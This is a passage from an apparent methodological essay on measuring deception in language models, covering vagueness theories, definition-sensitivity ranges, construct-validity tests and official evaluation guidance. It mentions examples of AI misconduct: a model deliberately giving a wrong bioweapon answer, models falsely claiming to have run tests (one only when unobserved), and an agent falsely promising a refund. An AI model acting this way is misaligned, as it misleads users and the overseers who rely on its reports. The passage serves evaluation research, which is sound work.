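Physicists have sometimes concluded that a quantity they thought they were measuring doesn't exist. In *Let’s Take the Metaphysical Bull by the Horns*, the philosopher van Fraassen gives the example of a rocket flight's duration. In classical physics the flight has one duration, which every accurate clock measures. According to relativity, a clock on a rocket travelling at 60% of the speed of light might record four years for a journey that takes five years by clocks on Earth, although none of the clocks is faulty. For van Fraassen, if proper measurements of a quantity don't agree, "there is no such quantity".

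The clocks' disagreement alone would not have shown that the flight had no single duration, because physicists could have blamed the moving clock. Relativity gave a better explanation. It predicted how much the clocks would differ and replaced classical duration with the space-time interval between departure and arrival, on which all observers agree. "How long did the flight take?" still has a definite answer once we say whose clock we mean, so the example is closer to context-dependence than to a borderline lie. Evaluators have no comparable theory that predicts which transcripts people will disagree about and offers better concepts to replace "lie".

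Isaac thinks agreement can also establish more than coherentists allow. Physicists measured Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole of a substance, from the jittering of tiny grains in a fluid, from the charge of the electron and from the blue of the sky. These methods relied on different assumptions, none of which included the answer. Isaac argues that their agreement on a precise number reveals a stable feature of the world, even if scientists later describe that feature differently. Chang, by contrast, thinks we can judge such results only by how well they fit the rest of our knowledge.

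Tests of deception haven't converged in this way. That is some evidence that there is no single definite property to measure, but it is weak, because thermometers didn't converge at first either.

### Three accounts of borderline cases

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a case borderline. Timothy Williamson holds that even a vague word has a sharp boundary, but we can't know where it is. On his view, an exact number of hairs separates bald people from everyone else. That number depends on how people use the word "bald", and a slight change in usage would move it without anyone noticing, so even a correct guess about a case near the boundary would be luck.

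On this view, Gemma's wrong answer about the bioweapon, which it immediately admitted was deliberate, either is or isn't a lie. If 12% of test B's transcripts are clear lies and 29% are borderline, there is one correct rate of lying between 12% and 41%, but nobody can find out exactly what it is.

Kit Fine holds that our use of a word leaves some cases undecided. We could make "lie" precise in several acceptable ways, and a statement is true only if it is true under all of them. "The model lies in at least 12% of transcripts" is then true, but "the model lies in exactly 25%" may be neither true nor false. Each acceptable definition must still treat related cases consistently. None could count Gemma's answer as a lie but excuse the same answer if Gemma had never admitted it was wrong.

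On a third account, the indeterminacy lies in how we interpret the speaker. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears someone say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine argued that two translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers would ever say and still conflict, and that no fact would settle which was correct.

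Donald Davidson accepted some indeterminacy of this kind but thought it fairly harmless, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, where different numbers describe the same temperature. Dennett thought two interpretations of the same person could differ more seriously, with quite different beliefs and even different predictions, each wrong in some cases, and no deeper fact that makes one of them right. If Dennett is right, even a perfectly precise definition of "lie" would not always settle whether a model had lied, because what the model believed might be indeterminate.

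### Could an experiment tell them apart?

It's hard to see how any experiment could decide between Williamson and Fine. Both would expect well-informed people to hesitate over borderline cases, disagree about them and sometimes change their minds. A rater who accepts both labels for a transcript may not know where the boundary is, as Williamson would say, or may have noticed that there isn't one, as Fine would say.

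The arguments between them are mostly about logic and language. Williamson keeps the familiar rule that every statement is either true or false, but has to explain how our careless use of a word could give it an exact boundary. Fine avoids that problem but has to accept that some exact number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, although no particular number is the right one.

Evaluators have a better chance of distinguishing a loosely defined word from an indeterminate belief. If informed raters agree about a transcript once "lie" is defined as any statement the model knows is false, their earlier disagreement was about the word. If they still disagree because they attribute different beliefs to the model, a more precise definition of "lie" won't settle the disagreement.

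Even then, the belief may be definite and the raters may lack the evidence to identify it. Quine's claim is about everything a speaker would ever say, which no experiment can collect in full.

Such disputes can last a long time. Michel (2020), in *Consciousness Science Underdetermined*, traces two central disagreements in consciousness research back to the 19th century, one over whether people are conscious of more than they can report and the other over the physical basis of consciousness. Michel suggests that researchers can keep their theories "come what may" (abstract, quoted in SelfAwarePatterns, *Consciousness science undetermined*, 2019).

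Individual measures are also in dispute. Michel, in *The Mismeasure of Consciousness*, argues that we don't know whether a common scale, on which people report how clearly they see something, measures what it should. *No validity without a theory* (2021) replies that this objection depends on theoretical assumptions that the scale's supporters probably don't share. Michel is not a general sceptic, though, and has since argued against the claim that calibration in the field is impossible.

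### Are psychological properties quantities?

Some psychologists take encouragement from the history of thermometry. People could once say only that one thing was hotter than another, and it took centuries to develop a proper scale. Stenner and colleagues, quoted by Larroulet Philippi, write that no attribute in the history of science was "born quantitative". If they are right, the lack of a good scale for dishonesty today doesn't mean there will never be one.

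The psychologist Joel Michell replies that temperature's success doesn't show that every property with degrees is a quantity. Similar doubts go back at least to the 19th century. Johannes von Kries thought it made no sense to call one pain exactly ten times as strong as another. The mathematician Jules Tannery pointed out that as an object in your hand gets hotter, the feeling of warmth turns into pain, which is a different kind of sensation. Dishonesty may be similar, since a plan to defraud someone doesn't seem to consist of many small exaggerations added together.

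Larroulet Philippi argues that Michell's objection relies on a description of psychological attributes that the optimists need not accept. Measurement doesn't require that we can combine amounts physically, as when we lay rods end to end. That older requirement would rule out temperature too.

Michell also complains that psychologists seldom test whether an attribute is a quantity. Borsboom and Mellenbergh reply that models such as the Rasch model provide a test. Suppose that in one scenario, model X lies in 50% of runs and model Y in 33%, so X's odds of lying are twice Y's. In a second scenario, X lies in 20% of runs. If a single scale describes both models, X's odds should again be twice Y's, so Y should lie in about 11% of runs. If Y lies in 30%, a single scale does not describe both models.

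A faulty judge or a misleading scenario might have caused the failure, so it doesn't prove that dishonesty isn't a quantity. *We Should Not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* notes that scientists and philosophers still disagree about what such tests presuppose.

Tal doubts that well-being questionnaires can be standardised as temperature was, partly because ethical considerations affect what they should measure. The same seems true of measures of honesty, since whether a tactful omission counts against a model is partly an ethical question. Regnault faced no such question when he chose between mercury and air thermometers.

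### How far the evidence can go

Evidence can still make indeterminacy more or less credible. Suppose the teams behind tests A and B have ruled out chance and think there is a 10% probability that indeterminacy explains the gap. They then calibrate their judges, match the conditions and score both sets of transcripts under the same definitions. The table gives invented probabilities for the case where the gap remains.

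| Explanation | Probability before the checks | Chance that the gap would remain | Probability if it does remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered error | 40% | 20% | 36% |
| Different conditions | 30% | 10% | 14% |
| Different definitions | 20% | 10% | 9% |
| Indeterminacy | 10% | 90% | 41% |

To get the last column, the teams multiply the two numbers in each row and divide each product by the sum of the products. Indeterminacy rises from 10% to 41%. If the gap had disappeared, indeterminacy would have fallen to about 1%.

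A second, independent set of checks with the same result would raise the figure from 41% to 79%. But if the second set used the same judges and the same kind of scenario, it would probably miss the same errors, and the figure would stay close to 41%. No number of checks would raise it to 100% as long as they might all miss the same error.

The result also depends on how good the teams think their checks are. If they believed that a hidden error had a 90% chance of surviving the checks, the probability of indeterminacy would rise only to 18%. They have to estimate that chance from a model of how their tests work, not from the scores alone, as one would expect from Tal's argument.

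The teams would have stronger evidence of indeterminacy if the disagreement followed the pattern it predicts, being concentrated in transcripts that informed raters consider borderline, persisting when the raters see fuller records, and disappearing when the teams add a rule for those cases. Many hidden errors would not produce this pattern, although some would, because judges also make more mistakes on difficult transcripts. If the teams found the pattern, they could reasonably treat indeterminacy as the best explanation, but they should be ready to abandon it if someone finds an ordinary fault, such as the software settings behind Singapore's low mathematics score.

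## What should an evaluator report when the definition is the problem?

When a loose definition seems to best explain a disagreement, evaluators can rescore the same transcripts under every definition they could reasonably defend and report the range of results beside the ordinary uncertainty. This definition-sensitivity analysis is a form of multiverse analysis, in which researchers repeat a study under many reasonable sets of choices to see whether its conclusion holds. *ASSERT* applied multiverse analysis to a test for deception, but kept the definition fixed and varied the judge, the simulated user and the standard of evidence.

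### Listing the definitions

Published work on deception offers many candidate definitions. Smith and colleagues focus on strategic deception, which requires an aim. *AI Deception* (2025), a survey, leaves out intention and counts signals that give someone a false belief and benefit the AI system. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition by Ward and colleagues that doesn't require lying, so true statements and omissions can count. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools, counts anything an agent tells the user that materially misleads them about the task, the agent's actions or the outcome.

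Chouldechova, Atalla and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* that evaluators need to define the context and the metric as carefully as the concept. Suppose each of 1,000 transcripts contains 20 statements, and 380 transcripts contain one misleading statement while the rest contain none. The model misleads in 38% of transcripts but in only 1.9% of statements, so evaluators should decide which of the two to count before they compare definitions of "misleading".

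Some defensible definitions are impossible to apply. *ASSERT* rejected one that covered only intentional falsehoods, because a transcript alone doesn't reveal intent. A team that leaves out such a definition should say so, or readers will think the range is more complete than it is. *ASSERT* also rejected a definition that covered only plainly false statements, because it would miss misleading omissions. That definition is easy to apply, so a sensitivity analysis could include it.

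### How far the rate can move

Suppose a team has 1,000 transcripts from model X and scores them under four definitions. "The record" means the files, tool results and messages the model had seen.

| Definition | What counts as deception | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded falsehoods | Statements that contradict the record and help the model earn a reward | 8% |
| All falsehoods | Any statement that contradicts the record | 17% |
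| Misleading accounts | Falsehoods, plus omissions and framing that leave a false impression | 29% |
| Overclaims | Misleading accounts, plus claims that are more certain than the record supports | 38% |

Of the 1,000 transcripts, 80 are deceptive under every definition, 620 under none and 300 under some but not all. The rate is therefore anywhere from 8% to 38%, depending only on the definition.

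If the transcripts are independent, sampling error adds about 1.7 percentage points either way to the lowest rate and 3 points to the highest, which widens the range to roughly 6–41%. With 100,000 transcripts, sampling error would almost disappear, but the range would still run from 8% to 38%. A full uncertainty budget would also include uncertainty from the phrasing and the judge.

A range is more suitable here than a standard uncertainty, because the four definitions are not a random sample from a larger group. Similarly, *ASSERT* reports how much the results change from one judge to another rather than estimating a variance, because its judges were chosen deliberately.

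Each definition in the example includes everything in the one before it. When definitions only partly overlap, similar rates can conceal a lot of disagreement, as they do for the judges in *ASSERT*. The paper reports the share of transcripts that each judge found compliant (80%, 82% and 95%), so Opus 4.7 found deception in 20% of the 120 transcripts, GPT-5.5 in 18% and Grok 4.3 in 5%. Opus and GPT-5.5 differ by only two points, but they both flagged the same 10 transcripts (8%), while at least one of them flagged 36 (30%). A team should therefore publish the number of disputed transcripts as well as the rates.

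Leaving out the disputed transcripts gives model X a deception rate of 80 out of 700, or 11.4%. Applying that rate to all 1,000 transcripts assumes that about 34 of the 300 disputed ones are deceptive, and nothing in the data supports that assumption.

### Ruling out definitions

The range depends on which definitions the team includes, and one poor definition can make it much wider. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists, propose a way to remove the poor ones. They turn Cronbach and Meehl's network of predictions into a set of inequalities that any acceptable measure m has to satisfy:

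Corr(m, Z) ≥ c

|Corr(m, W)| ≤ d

(mean of m in group 1 − mean of m in group 0) / σ ≥ δ

Here Z should be related to the construct, W should be distinct from it, and σ is the standard deviation of m. The two groups should differ on the construct. Researchers choose the thresholds c, d and δ from theory or earlier evidence. The measures that pass every test form the admissible set, and the researchers report the lowest and highest results these measures give.

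Suppose the team predicts that models with higher rates of deception will receive more confirmed complaints from misled users (a correlation of at least 0.40). It also predicts that the rate will have little to do with the length of a model's answers (at most 0.30), and that models trained to mislead people will score at least half a standard deviation above the others. It then tests many models and gets these results:

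| Definition | Correlation with complaints | Correlation with length | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded falsehoods | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| All falsehoods | 0.52 | 0.10 | 1.1 |
| Misleading accounts | 0.58 | 0.18 | 1.2 |
| Overclaims | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.6 |

The narrowest definition fails because it misses much of what users complain about. The broadest fails because long answers contain more claims and so more chances to overclaim. The other two pass, which narrows the range for model X from 8–38% to 17–29%.

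Dell and Rambachan recommend publishing how far each measure is from each threshold. Here, lowering the first threshold from 0.40 to 0.30 would readmit the narrowest definition and extend the range down to 8%. The correlations are also uncertain. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.31 has a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.66, so the data would be weak evidence on whether that definition belongs in the set.

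Evaluators have few well-supported predictions about deception in language models, so a definition may fail a test because the prediction behind the test is wrong. Dell and Rambachan therefore prefer a few well-measured relations to a long list of doubtful ones, and they want some of the measures to come from a different method. Complaints that people have checked would qualify, but a second score from the same judge model would not.

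When scoring takes little effort, teams can also easily try many definitions and publish the most convenient one. Dell and Rambachan's lecture *Measurement in the Age of AI* (2026) cites Bauman and colleagues, who replicated 37 annotation tasks from social science and found that rewording the prompts could make almost any result statistically significant. Teams should write down their definitions, predictions and thresholds before they see any scores.

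### Ranking models whose ranges overlap

Two models can have overlapping ranges and still have a clear order, provided the team compares them under one definition at a time. Suppose it also tests models Y and Z on 1,000 transcripts each:

| Definition | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded falsehoods | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| All falsehoods | 17% | 25% | 19% |
| Misleading accounts | 29% | 36% | 26% |
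| Overclaims | 38% | 47% | 31% |

Y's deception rate is higher than X's under every definition, by six to nine percentage points, and each gap is more than three standard errors. The ranges across definitions still overlap a great deal (8–38% for X and 14–47% for Y). On Fine's account of vagueness, it is true that Y deceives more often than X, even though neither has a single correct rate.

For models X and Z, the team should report that the order depends on the definition. Z tells more rewarded falsehoods than X but overclaims less, and both gaps are too large for chance to explain well.

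*ASSERT*'s results show both patterns, though across judges rather than definitions. Its three judges found deception in 36%, 3% and 1% of Opus 4.7's transcripts and, in the same order, 50%, 33% and 3% of Grok 4.3's. Opus had the lower rate with every judge, although the last gap amounts to about three transcripts. The ranking of Opus and GPT-5.5 depends on the judge. GPT-5.5 as judge found deception in 18% of its own transcripts and 36% of Opus's, while Opus as judge found it in 3% of its own and 20% of GPT-5.5's.

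*ASSERT* advises against basing a release decision on a gap between models that is smaller than the shift caused by changing the judge or another part of the test. If "shift" means the change in each model's own rate, the rule is too strict for X and Y. Changing the definition moves both rates in the same direction by 30 points or more, but changes the gap between them by only three points.

### Repairing the concept

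A team can try to narrow the range by making its definition more specific. *AgentDecept* counts silence as concealment only if the model knew a material fact and its reply left the user with a false understanding. It does not count reliance on a corrupted tool result if the model had no reason to notice the corruption.

Detailed rules settle many cases, but rarely all of them. Under *ASSERT*'s rules, a timely and specific hedge can stop a statement from counting as a misrepresentation, but a later correction does not undo one. When Gemma gave a wrong answer about a bioweapon and admitted it in the next sentence, the admission could count as either a hedge or a later correction.

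Another team may write different rules. *ASSERT* acknowledges that editing a definition only moves the researchers' freedom of choice into the written specification. *CARE-MH* (2026), which compares benchmarks for mental-health chatbots, found that the same metric gave consistent results across benchmarks, and that metrics with similar aims but different definitions were a major source of inconsistency.

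Adding rules can by itself raise the score. Suppose a transcript counts as deceptive if it breaks any of k rules, and the judge wrongly reports a breach of any given rule with probability α. If the errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm on an honest transcript is 1 − (1 − α)ᵏ. When α is 2%, that chance is about 10% with five rules and 18% with ten.

Splitting the construct avoids some arguments about what belongs in it. Bean and colleagues found that 61.2% of the benchmarks they reviewed measured something defined as a composite, and they recommend measuring the parts separately. For model X, the team could report falsehoods in 17% of transcripts, other misleading accounts in a further 12% and other overclaims in a further 9%. But nobody has said how to weigh these against one another, and a reader who wants one number may just add them back up to 38%.

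The reported figures also depend on how a team assigns transcripts to the parts. *AgentDecept* gives each deceptive transcript one main label, checking for falsehoods first, then misleading ambiguity, then concealment. A transcript that contains both a falsehood and concealment therefore counts only under falsehoods, so the figure for concealment is lower than the share of transcripts that contain it.

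Measuring a narrower behaviour, such as stating a known falsehood or claiming to have run a test that never ran, leaves fewer disputed cases but may omit what people cared about. Suppose two models each falsely claim to have run tests in 6% of transcripts. One is careless, and the other does it only when it expects nobody to check. They get the same score, although people who worry about deception have the second model in mind.

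Automated scoring makes this kind of substitution tempting. *Best Practice* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of evaluation bodies from ten governments, warns that automation can favour constructs that machines score easily over the ones of real interest. Salaudeen and colleagues would have the team say whether its claim is about the behaviour or the construct. A team that counted false claims about tests should say so in the title and leave out "deception".

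Reporting the whole range keeps the broad concept and shows how loose it is. But a developer can then quote the 8% and a critic the 38%, and neither would be misreporting the study. Publishing the rate under each definition, with a few of the disputed transcripts, makes selective quotation easier to spot.

The last option is to drop the construct and describe only what the model did. This makes sense if no definition produces the predicted results. In that case, Dell and Rambachan suggest looking for stable patterns in the data first and forming concepts from them later. But the report then leaves open whether the model is deceptive, and readers will probably draw their own conclusions less carefully than the evaluators would have.

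### When someone has to say yes or no

Suppose a developer will not release a model that deceives in more than a fixed share of transcripts. Model X fails a 5% limit and passes a 50% limit under all four definitions, so the developer can apply either limit without settling what deception is. If the limit is 40%, all of X's estimated rates are below it, but the interval around the highest reaches 41%, so more transcripts would help determine whether X passes.

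X passes a 25% limit under the two narrower definitions and fails it under the two broader ones. More transcripts will not change that, so someone has to choose a definition. Deciding what share of raters must accept a label before an item counts as positive is a similar choice, which Guerdan and colleagues describe as "a policy determination".

The purpose of the limit should guide the choice of definition. If the limit is meant to protect people who rely on a chatbot's advice, the definition should cover omissions and overclaims, because these can hurt users whether or not the model gains anything. A limit meant to catch models that cheat for reward could reasonably use the narrowest definition.

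Evaluators know best which transcripts each definition covers, but this gives them no special authority over how much risk other people should bear. The developer has an interest in passing. For a legal limit, a regulator or legislature that answers to the public should therefore choose the definition, and evaluators should explain the consequences of each option. Whoever chooses should do so before seeing the new model's scores, perhaps after reading disputed transcripts from an older model.

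People may still disagree about a definition, in which case a panel could vote on it. *The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference with participants from 11 countries, calls disagreement over how AI systems should behave "fundamentally unsolvable", but notes that many institutions accept voting as a way to handle it.

Developers could use this reasoning as an excuse to dismiss any bad result as "indeterminate". Suppose a developer reported that its previous model deceived in 12% of transcripts, using the broadest definition, and now reports 8% for model X, using the narrowest. The rate appears to have fallen, but under the broadest definition it has risen from 12% to 38%. A developer that changes its definition should rescore its older models with the new one, and its competitors' models too if it compares itself with them.

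Model X deceived in 80 transcripts under any reading of the definition, and its developer should investigate those however the other 300 are classified. Even a disputed transcript may describe real harm. If an agent tells a customer that a refund is on its way but never sent one, the customer is out of pocket whether or not this counts as deception.

### What official guidance recommends

Guidance from 2025 and 2026 is mostly about choosing one definition and stating it clearly. *The Singapore Consensus* notes that existing tests often have weak construct validity for concepts such as deception. It treats better measurement as a research problem and sets no rules for reports. Its glossary specifies only how the document uses each term and doesn't claim that its definitions are better than others.

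In January 2026, the US standards agency NIST published *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2), a draft of voluntary practices. NIST invited comments until the end of March, and its list of news in early December included no final version. As the journalist Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, the draft recommends that evaluators specify the construct and the intended use of the results, and document whether each benchmark measures the construct directly or is only a proxy. They should also give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope.

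Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the draft's caution that the statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format. It may not account for the choice of definition either. An interval of 35% to 41% for model X's broadest rate does not show that another definition would give 8%.

The International Network's July 2026 guidance is more specific about definitions. It says that evaluators should give a precise operational definition in advance, state what it excludes, measure any sub-components separately and discuss the limits of the test's construct validity. The wording closely follows Bean and colleagues' checklist. But the guidance does not cover how to interpret results or how to test propensities, so most tests of honesty and deception fall outside it. It also mentions that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose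 AI requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. That list does not include construct validity.

NIST observes that reports on models often lack details readers need to assess validity, and it lists the best way to report results among its open questions. Another NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), lets each organisation build an assessment around its own objectives, which leaves the choice of concepts to the organisation.

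Releasing transcripts could help a great deal with disputes over definitions. The AI 800-2 draft describes this as an emerging practice, according to Princeton's comment. Someone who rejected all four definitions of deception could rescore model X's 1,000 released transcripts under a fifth. But publication would also expose the test questions, which the International Network suggests keeping private so that developers can't train on them. A team that needs to protect its questions could let outside reviewers rescore the transcripts without taking copies.
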